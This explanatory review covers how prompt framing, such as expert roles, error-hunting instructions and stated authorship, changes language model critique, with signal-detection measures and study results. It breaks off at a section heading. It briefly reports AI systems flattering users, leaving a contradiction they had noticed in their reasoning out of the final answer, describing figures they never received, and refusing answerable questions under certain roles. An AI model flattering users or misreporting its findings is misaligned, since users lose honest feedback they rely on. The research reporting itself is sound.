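# Effects of role and instruction framing on language model critique and generation

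## What is framing, and how is its effect on a model measured?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives, which is called the prompt. People use these models to criticize essays, code and research papers, and to draft new text. A model often criticizes the same essay differently when the wording around it changes. Framing is everything in a prompt that changes how a task is presented without changing the material itself. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. *FramingQA* (2026) describes their "framing effect" as a bias in which people's decisions change with how logically equivalent options are described. The framings users give language models are often not equivalent, since asking a model to find faults is a different request from asking for its opinion.

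Suppose someone pastes the same paragraph into three separate chats. In it, the writer argues that pupils in the front row scored 12 points higher in the final exam than pupils at the back, so schools should move their weakest pupils to the front. The argument has a real flaw, because keen pupils may have chosen the front row, and moving the others there would then do nothing. Asked to "review this paragraph", the model might summarize the claim and point out that the pupils may have chosen their own seats. Asked to "find the flaws", it might make the same point more bluntly and add that the paragraph gives no sample size, does not name the school and never defines "weakest". Told "I wrote this, what do you think?", it might praise a clear and practical argument and mention the seating problem only as a suggestion at the end, or not at all.

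The fault-finding prompt produced the longest list, but the model may have just included weaker complaints rather than detected more problems. The praise may have been only politeness, or it may have displaced the one important objection. Comparing the three replies does not show which happened in either case.

### The parts of a prompt

A chat prompt consists of messages, each labeled with its source. The system message usually comes first and contains standing instructions from whoever built the application. User messages contain what the person types, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and software, gives an example in which the system message describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model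 correctly answers none, but in pirate dialect because of the system message.

Before the model runs, software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers to show where each message begins and who sent it. The model continues this sequence, and its training determines how the sender labels affect what it writes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the application developer's instructions above the user's and gives no authority to quoted text or earlier assistant messages. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the application developer's messages "developer" messages. Developers can insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, which lets an experimenter present someone else's essay as the model's own work.

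The position of the framing in the prompt also matters. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains that a model computes an internal state for every token at each layer, and that each state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. A description of the reviewer placed before an essay can therefore affect how the model processes the essay, while an instruction placed after it can only affect what the model does with the results.

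Experiments vary four elements of a framing. A role, or persona, is an identity that the prompt assigns to the model, such as "you are a skeptical reviewer". A task instruction tells the model what to do, such as "list the errors" or "write a story". Stated authorship is any claim about whose work the text is, and user attitude is any sign of what the user feels or hopes to hear, such as "I'm proud of this one". Everyday prompts often combine these elements. Compared with "Review this", the prompt "I wrote this, what do you think?" states an author and also replaces the instruction with an open question. If the reply is kinder, an experimenter can't tell which change caused it.

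### How a model produces a reply

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors high-scoring tokens. With s_i as the score of token i and T as the temperature, the probability of that token is

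p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing among only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top word's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. One different word early in a critique ("However" in place of "Overall") can change all the text that follows, so two runs of the same prompt may raise different objections.

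Temperature can affect accuracy as well as variety. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small and fairly old models on factual questions at seven temperatures. On a set of trivia questions, the accuracy of one model, the base version of Llama-3-8B, fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0. If an experimenter compares two framings at different temperatures, any difference in the results could therefore come from the framing, the temperature, or both.

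Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, does not guarantee identical replies either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 distinct completions. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog, the main cause is that the load on a provider's servers keeps changing, which changes how many requests they process together. This slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. Some newer models no longer support the temperature setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is one of them, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so anyone testing it has to use the provider's default and repeat each prompt many times.

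Training explains why a remark such as "I wrote this" might affect a model's reply. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, partly on human judgments of which replies are better. Suppose the people judging replies see a user proudly share a poem, and they pick warm replies slightly more often than frank ones. Training then makes warm replies more likely after similar cues, even if no one meant to teach flattery. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces this explanation of sycophancy (output adapted to please the user, even if that makes it wrong) to a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and others. In one well-known case, OpenAI said that an April 2025 update had made its model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and partly blamed an added reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (quoted in *SpecEval*,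 2025).

Adjusting to the user is not always flattery. A gentler explanation may be better for a beginner, for example. Batzner and colleagues warn that tests which give the user an invented identity may confuse sycophancy with personalization. In criticism, the concern is feedback sycophancy, where the assessment itself becomes more favorable because of who wrote the text or what the user hopes to hear.

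### Separating better judgment from more objections

A framing can change how accurately a model tells flawed work from sound work, and how readily it objects regardless of the work's quality. Tone is separate from both, since a model can deliver the same three objections warmly or coldly. A framing might also make critiques vary more between runs without changing the average critique.

Accuracy and readiness to object are the hardest to separate, but a few simple measures help. Suppose a model labels each text in a collection as flawed or sound, and the experimenter knows the right answers. The hit rate, H, which many papers call recall, is the share of flawed texts that the model flags. If a study counts individual flaws instead of texts, the hit rate is the share of real flaws flagged. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound texts that the model flags. Precision is the share of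 flagged items that really are flawed.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines H and F into two further numbers. The theory pictures each text as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed texts give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

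d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A higher d' means the reviewer is better at telling flawed work from sound work. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when it objects readily.

In a hypothetical example, a model given a neutral prompt flags 50% of the flawed texts (its hit rate) and 10% of the sound ones (its false alarm rate). With a harsh prompt, its hit rate rises to 80% and its false alarm rate to 33%.

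| Prompt | H | F | d' | c | Precision if half the texts are flawed | Precision if a tenth are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 83% | 36% |
| Harsh | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.28 | −0.20 | 71% | 21% |

The harsh prompt catches many more flaws, but it only lowers the model's threshold for flagging a text and doesn't make the model better at telling flawed texts from sound ones. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the collection. In 1,000 texts of which half are flawed, the harsh prompt catches 150 more flawed texts and wrongly flags 115 more sound ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 are flawed, it catches 30 more and wrongly flags 207 more, and nearly four out of five of all its flags are on sound texts. Someone hunting for security holes might accept that, while a journal editor probably would not. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are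 right, is a poor guide here because it rises from 70% to about 74% in the evenly split collection and falls from 86% to 68% in the other, although the model's d' is the same throughout.

Real models show similar patterns. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two older open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, often needlessly.

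Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift closer to the invented one. They asked five models to audit restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied only the account of checking that came with each recommendation and whether the customer reviews used as evidence named the restaurant. When the reviews did not name it, adding a detailed account of checking cut accuracy from 80% to 70%. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%, c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, and d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The models had become more suspicious, but the effect was very uneven. False alarms barely changed in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose from 58% to nearly 100% in Qwen3-next-80b. The evidence that d' did not fall is weaker than it looks, because the models caught almost every planted error in every condition. The d' figures therefore depend on a miss rate of 1.4% without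 the account, which is about four missed errors in 285 judgments.

Broader evidence comes from a different task, deciding whether to refuse a request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept the set of safe and unsafe requests fixed for each of 13 models and changed only the system prompt. All 13 models were more ready to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. With the other factors set aside, the type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in response bias (c) and 8% of the variation in discriminability (d'). Refusing a request is different from criticizing a text, and the three most advanced models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, the result is a reason to rule out a change in readiness first when a new prompt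 seems to improve a model's judgment.

The two formulas don't give a usable value if a model flags every flawed text, because z(H) is then infinite. Researchers therefore usually add 0.5 to the count of flags and 1 to the number of texts, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21.

A more serious problem is that the formulas assume an equal spread of evidence among flawed and sound texts. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions of the trivia experiment and its companion, often with a ratio near 0.6. At that ratio, a reviewer who starts from the neutral row of the table and only becomes more willing to object would have a hit rate of 0.69 and a false alarm rate of 0.33. The calculated d' would fall from 1.28 to 0.94, even though the reviewer's judgment had not worsened. Small changes in d' are therefore weak evidence of a change in judgment when c has changed a lot.

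The criterion can also reflect a model's preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked the same questions in reversed form, so that "No" rather than "Yes" meant the model should act. They found that in four of 16 models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for answering "No". A study of criticism can use the same check by asking both whether a text is flawed and whether it is sound.

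### What a controlled comparison needs

An experimenter can attribute a difference to framing only by keeping the text identical and changing one element at a time. A fair test of stated authorship would compare "I wrote this paragraph. Review it." with "A stranger wrote this paragraph. Review it." Testing several wordings of each is safer, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did with three variants per condition, because any single wording may affect the result for reasons unrelated to the framing.

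Each prompt also has to run several times, so that researchers don't mistake random variation for an effect. They still need enough different texts, because three verdicts on one recommendation provide good evidence about that recommendation but little about others. Chen and colleagues analyzed 4,551 judgments, but these came from 19 tasks, so they rightly treated the task as the unit in their statistics.

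The experiment also needs an answer key. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two wordings can legitimately mean different things, different answers aren't a sign of failure. "Find the flaws" is a fair request for more objections, so researchers need the key to check whether the extra ones are true. They often build it by planting errors, as Chen and colleagues did by recommending a restaurant that failed exactly one of the user's requirements. Planted errors are easy to score, but they may be easier to spot than the muddled reasoning in a real draft.

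Open-ended critiques are harder to score. A complaint that is not in the answer key might be invented, or it might be a real flaw that the experimenter missed. The false alarm rate also has no denominator, because there is no natural way to count the things a critique correctly did not flag. Studies of open-ended critique usually have to rely on hit rate and precision, which cannot by themselves separate sensitivity from criterion.

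Because human graders are slow and expensive, many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. The judge also has a prompt, and framing affects it too. *Context Over Content* (2026) held 1,520 responses constant and varied a single sentence about the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient but never mentioned the sentence in their written reasoning. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two prompts intended as equivalent changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases. However, one of the prompts also contained step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

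Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that even one of their stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Asking the same judge again helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

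A particular risk in studying framing is that the judge mistakes a severe tone for insight and so credits the harsh prompt with better criticism. Gupta and Tanwisuth hid the original prompt from the judge, which removes one source of bias, but the judge can still see the critique's tone. Comparing the judge with human graders is a stronger check. Chen and colleagues had two models sort 934 stated reasons for wrongly rejecting a recommendation, then had two people sort 103 of them without seeing the models' labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the people agreed with the models at 0.71 to 0.76 and with each other at 0.87.

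## Does telling a model it is an expert improve its answers?

Many users begin a prompt by giving the model an expert role, such as "You are an experienced lawyer". The practice spread soon after ChatGPT appeared. *What is the single best way of improving your GPT prompts?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended asking for the causes of inflation as the economist Milton Friedman might explain them, on the theory that a famous name directs the model towards the more intelligent of its possible answers. By the start of 2024, online guides commonly recommended role prompts, as The Markup (2024) reported.

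An expert role could make a model's answers more accurate. It could also improve their style, making them fuller, better organized or more professional in tone. Researchers can check accuracy against an answer key, but they usually rely on human or LLM judges for style, and a judge may prefer a polished answer that is wrong. Studies that seem to disagree about expert roles have often measured different things.

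The early case for expert roles relied on a model's ratings of the answers. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions, then respond as that expert. On a sample of 500, GPT-4 rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the answer written without a role better 23% of the time. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and the study did not test whether they were more accurate.

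The descriptions included subject matter as well as a role. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the description mentioned electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer covered these forces and the plain answer did not, so the description may have worked partly as an outline. A generic line asking the model to answer as an expert in the field left the average answer length almost unchanged, at 109 words.

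Later in 2023, Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. In the revised version of the paper, which covers nine open models, no role did significantly better than having no role, and some did worse. Roles from the same field as the question did only slightly better than other roles.

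Picking the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy significantly, but methods for predicting the best role often did no better than picking at random. Chance alone could produce this pattern. If each of 162 roles independently had only a 1% chance of correcting a wrong answer, at least one would correct it about 80% of the time.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) report that by late 2025, guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggested giving models expert roles. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested this advice on six models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were from two standard test sets, with 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 on engineering,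 law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

Some prompts told the model it was a "world-class expert" in the subject of the question, and others told it that it was an expert in a related or unrelated subject. Three other roles suggested ignorance: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

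On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved accuracy for five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert roles tested on that benchmark. For example, the engineering expert role raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.3 to 14.8).

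An odder exception appeared on GPQA Diamond, where the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. Expertise can't explain that result, which is also a reason for caution about the gains in Gemini 2.0 Flash. With this many combinations of model and prompt, a few sizable differences are likely to appear for no general reason. The five gains also share a single baseline, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

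Roles that suggested ignorance did more consistent harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. One explanation for the difference is that developers already train chat models to give good answers by default, so an expert role adds little, whereas telling a model to act as a toddler is close to asking it to make mistakes.

When told it was an expert in the wrong subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The role made the model less willing to answer but did not reduce its knowledge.

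The system prompt already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the study measured only what an expert role adds to mild praise. However, Zheng and colleagues compared their roles with a prompt containing just the question and also found no gain.

### Irrelevant details in a role

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) first asked what a role should do. They reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. One of these, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues), used the role of a coin for a coin-flipping task. Fifteen of the 21 papers tested only OpenAI models, and some had no comparison without a role.

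The team then set three expectations. An expert role should not make a model worse, an irrelevant detail should change nothing, and a persona with more relevant knowledge should outperform one with less. They tested these on nine open models from 2024 and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If M(p) is a model's accuracy with persona p, and M(none) is its accuracy without one, then

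Expertise advantage = M(expert) − M(none)

Robustness = the lowest value of M(p) − M(none) among the irrelevant personas

Fidelity measures how closely the ranking of personas by accuracy matches the expected ranking. It is the number of persona pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the expected order, from most to least accurate, is inequalities expert, algebra expert, general math expert. If the actual order is algebra, inequalities, general math, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so fidelity is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

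Expert roles met the first expectation on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. That count includes every task without a significant loss, and gains were less common. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results. When the role named a moderately specific field, such as ancient history, the model improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. With very narrow roles, Gemma-2-27b got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

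The irrelevant details were a name, such as "Your name is Gustavo", or a favorite color. They significantly affected 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The robustness measure overstates the effect of a typical detail because it takes the worst of twelve names or six colors. If names only shifted accuracy at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of twelve would still average about 1.6 points below the baseline. That is far too little to explain a drop of almost 30 points. Irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average across models and tasks.

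Relevant details about the expert had the expected effect, but it was small. Each step up in education added 0.7 points, each step up in specialization added 0.8, and each step toward a closer match between the expert's field and the task added 0.2.

Plain roles such as "You are an expert in math" brought no significant average gain, but roles that another model, Gemma-2-27b, wrote after reading each question did. Like the physicist in Xu and colleagues, such roles can contain useful hints. In one task, models had to answer from a passage whose facts the experimenters had altered. An example role that they gave Gemma to imitate described an expert in applying a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That phrase is a task instruction and would probably help without the expert role.

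### Gains in writing and losses in knowledge

The effect of a role may depend on the task. Hu, Rostami and Thomason proposed in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) that a persona strengthens what a model learned late in its training, such as tone, format and when to refuse, but interferes with the factual knowledge and reasoning it learned earlier, while learning to predict text. They tested six small open models with 12 personas, each written at three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to about 150 tokens.

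In the paper's main results, accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. The paper tested open-ended tasks with MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores replies from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, and also raised them for writing, role-play and reasoning. Scores fell by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category has only 10 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

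Fuller results for five of the models are below. The matched persona is the one that suits the task, and the random figure is the average over all 12 personas.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matched | MMLU, random | Writing, no persona | Writing, matched | Extraction, no persona | Extraction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 7.20 | 7.30 | 6.15 | 6.35 |
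| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.05 | 7.45 | 8.98 | 6.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 7.35 | 7.20 | 5.55 | 7.20 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 7.95 | 7.70 | 7.61 | 6.80 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 7.60 | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.90 |

The matched persona lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models, the writing score in four, and the extraction score in three. The evidence that expert personas improve writing is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they lower scores on knowledge tests.

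Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may activate an "instruction-following mode" at the expense of factual recall, but they did not test this directly. They did not measure what happened inside the models or try an equally long prompt without a persona. Longer personas did more harm, which fits their explanation, but the same result would be expected if any long, irrelevant text disturbed the model. Random personas did about as much harm as matched ones, which suggests that expertise is not the cause.

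Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect lost recall. The team scored MMLU answers by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D right after the question, rather than having the model write out an answer. On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. The persona for those questions described only a capable, helpful assistant, so the drop probably comes from a disturbance in how the model picked a letter or from a fault in the setup. Removing that model's default system prompt, without adding a persona, also lowered its accuracy on the whole test by 4.4 points.

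The team's remedy, PRISM, trains a small add-on to imitate the answers that the persona improved, and a switch that turns the add-on off when it is unlikely to help. In Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised the average MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76.

### Better answers, or answers that judges like?

While building PRISM, Hu and colleagues first had each model score its own answers, with and without a persona. Mistral-7B preferred the answers it wrote as a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons, but the stronger judge used for MT-Bench gave it a math score of 9.05 without that persona and 6.10 with it. The team concluded that Mistral-7B was rewarding long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong.

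Scoring each quality of an answer separately is more informative than recording one overall preference. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, by then an old model, answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared giving it no role, a general expert role, or a detailed role retrieved from a collection of 38 by one of two methods. The better method shortlisted roles by their similarity to the question and had a second model choose among them. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

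With the better retrieval method, adding the role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The judge's rating of accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. The average over all six qualities was highest with no role, at 4.390 against 4.382, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

The type of question mattered more. When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain, answers in the retrieved roles scored slightly higher than answers without a role (4.40 against 4.38). When they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, answers without a role scored higher (4.44 against 4.32). Answers in the retrieved roles were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. The experimenters deliberately used role descriptions that encouraged specialist framing and professional terminology, which partly explains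 why these answers had more depth and less clarity.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did more to separate depth from length, and used newer models. The study took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and made a second version of each without the role. An LLM judge then checked the replies of eight models against the same list of requirements for both versions. In GPT-5.4, the role raised scores for expert depth by 7.7% of the scale and for complete, usable procedures by 10.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, with almost no change in depth and a 4.7% drop in procedures.

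Both gains remained after the team adjusted for length. Three people also scored 100 pairs of replies, and they agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. Judges from other companies confirmed the gains in depth and procedures, so a preference for long answers can't fully explain them. The study therefore shows that roles can add substance to an answer, but the judges disagreed about whether roles made the factual content more or less correct.

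The added detail also had drawbacks. Replies in a role contained more unsupported statistics, names and citations, mainly because they were longer. The largest drawback was that they followed exact instructions, such as a word limit or a banned word, less often. The share of replies that obeyed every instruction, as checked by a program rather than a judge, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models.

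### When a role is useful

A short role description can tell the model the intended audience, tone and format. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model was asked to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report. When given the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line and listed three specific points for comment. Many people would prefer that email, and the model needed no new knowledge to write it.

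The case against expert roles is that they add no facts to what the model has learned. They can only change which parts of its knowledge the model uses and how it presents them. In the studies with answer keys, expert roles rarely improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. None of those studies included a model released in 2026, so results may differ for current systems, though there is no evidence yet that they do.

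Basil and colleagues recommend working on task-specific instructions instead. A user could replace "You are a senior cardiologist" with a request to explain the options to a junior doctor, rank them by urgency and say what would change the ranking. Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model whom it was talking to gave slightly better accuracy than telling it who it was, which weakly supports this approach. None of these studies compared a role with a plain list of everything the role implies, so it is still unclear whether the label itself adds anything.

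## Does asking a model to look for errors help it find real ones?

A user can ask a model to review a text without assigning it an expert role. The simplest instruction is to check the text for errors. This usually produces more objections, but the extra ones may be real flaws or false alarms.

Without an instruction to look for errors, models often accept a faulty premise and answer anyway. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, all since replaced, on 1,200 mathematics problems with planted errors. In one problem, 10% of a library's books were in German, but a later sentence put the figure at 20%. They gave each model every problem twice, once on its own and once with a request to check the premises before answering and report any errors. The request raised the average share of flaws that models pointed out from 26% to 66%. GPT-4o's share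 rose from 11.0% to 57.4%, and o4-mini's from 4.0% to 74.2%.

Part of this gain probably came from models reporting flaws they had already detected. In one problem, a girl used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the text also gave the amount as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, mentioned the contradiction several times in that reasoning. It then chose 182 yards and left the contradiction out of its final answer.

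Li and colleagues did not add the request to any sound problems, so they have no false alarm rate for it. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models object to faulty requests for recommendations, measures false alarms but doesn't compare instructions. On 400 matched pairs of requests, 11 models caught 49.5% of the flawed ones and wrongly faulted only 0.55% of the sound ones. Those rates give a d' of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3, so the models could tell the two kinds apart well but were strongly biased against objecting. An instruction that lowered c to 0.6 without changing d' would raise the hit rate to about 75% and the false alarm rate to only 3%, so it could be useful even if it didn't improve the models' judgment.

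Asking a model to look for errors helps much less when the model can't tell flawed material from sound material. In an experiment from *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With a standard prompt, it never explicitly disputed a false premise. When told to challenge premises, it disputed 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound questions, and in one case insisted that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Its d', a measure of how well it distinguished the two kinds of question, was only 0.47. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, which is no better than objecting at random.

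### Planted errors in research papers

Research papers are a harder test, because the reviewer may have to compare statements that are many pages apart. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, took 165 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. Some edits made a number in the abstract contradict the results, for example by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each paper and checked that a reviewer could find the error.

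The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models that were well behind the strongest models of 2026. A review received credit only if it identified both where an error was and what was wrong. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when instructed to verify the paper's claims (odds ratio 2.05).

Asking the models to look for errors raised Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 22% and Pixtral's from 18% to 25% when they received only the text. When they also received the figures, Qwen's rate rose from 6% to 16% and Pixtral's from 14% to 25%. Supplying the figures lowered detection under the ordinary prompt, and it also raised the scores the models gave.

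Alharbi describes the instruction as a single sentence in the abstract but lists several checks in the methods section. The models had to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables matched their content. These checks closely match the errors Alharbi planted. The experiment is therefore better evidence for telling a model where to look than for simply asking it to find errors.

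Alharbi used the verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so we also can't tell whether the models' judgment improved. A lower threshold for objecting could explain the whole gain if, for example, the false alarm rate on comparable sound statements had risen from 2% to 5%.

In the ordinary reviews, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends. Both gave text-only papers average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, whether human reviewers had clearly rejected the papers (averaging 3.4) or clearly accepted them (6.8). Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had not received. Adding prestigious or obscure university affiliations did not measurably change the scores or error detection.

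Newer models did much better in a similar test. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as typos or contradictions between sections. They tested three models and also ran one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, inside Claude Code, which lets the model run code and open files.

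The shortest prompt was one sentence asking for a report in the style of a journal referee, so it included a mild role. A 471-word prompt named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples. A 5,946-word prompt added detailed procedures, such as checking every mention of a figure or result against the item itself. The models also reviewed clean copies of the papers, and automated checks and LLM judges decided which errors flagged in those copies were clearly false. The table gives the results for the three prompts in order of length.

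| Model | Field | Planted errors detected (short / medium / long) | Flags on clean copies judged false (short / medium / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 37% / 53% / 53% | 1% / 19% / 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 61% / 69% / 61% | 9% / 17% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 12% / 21% / 37% | 7% / 27% / 6% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 29% / 53% / 61% | 7% / 17% / 4% |
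| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 44% / 66% / 72% | 6% / 11% / 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 64% / 76% / 81% | 9% / 21% / 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11% / 49% / 51% | 4% / 21% / 23% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34% / 67% / 73% | 7% / 12% / 7% |

The last column shows the share of flags that were wrong. It is not a false alarm rate, and it depends partly on how many valid minor complaints the model made.

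Naming the kinds of error raised detection in every row. On the astrophysics papers, it also made a much larger share of the flags false, mostly because of mistaken complaints about mathematics. The long prompt avoided most of that increase and still detected more errors than the short one, except with GPT-5.5, where the detection rates were about the same. This suggests that detailed procedures made the reviews more selective.

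GPT-5.5's results on the machine-learning papers point the same way. The long prompt raised its detection rate from 64% to 81%, while its false flags on the clean copies fell from 12 to 9. The share of flags that were false rose only because the total number of flags fell from 131 to 69. A lower threshold for flagging would not alone both raise detection and reduce false flags, so this is some of the best evidence that an instruction can help a model tell real errors from false ones. But the counts are small, and the LLM judges often disagreed about whether a general complaint was false. People checked the judges' work only on detection, and only for one paper.

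The choice of model mattered even more than the prompt. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 detected about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alharbi's low detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how well stronger models detect errors, though the two studies used different papers and errors.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

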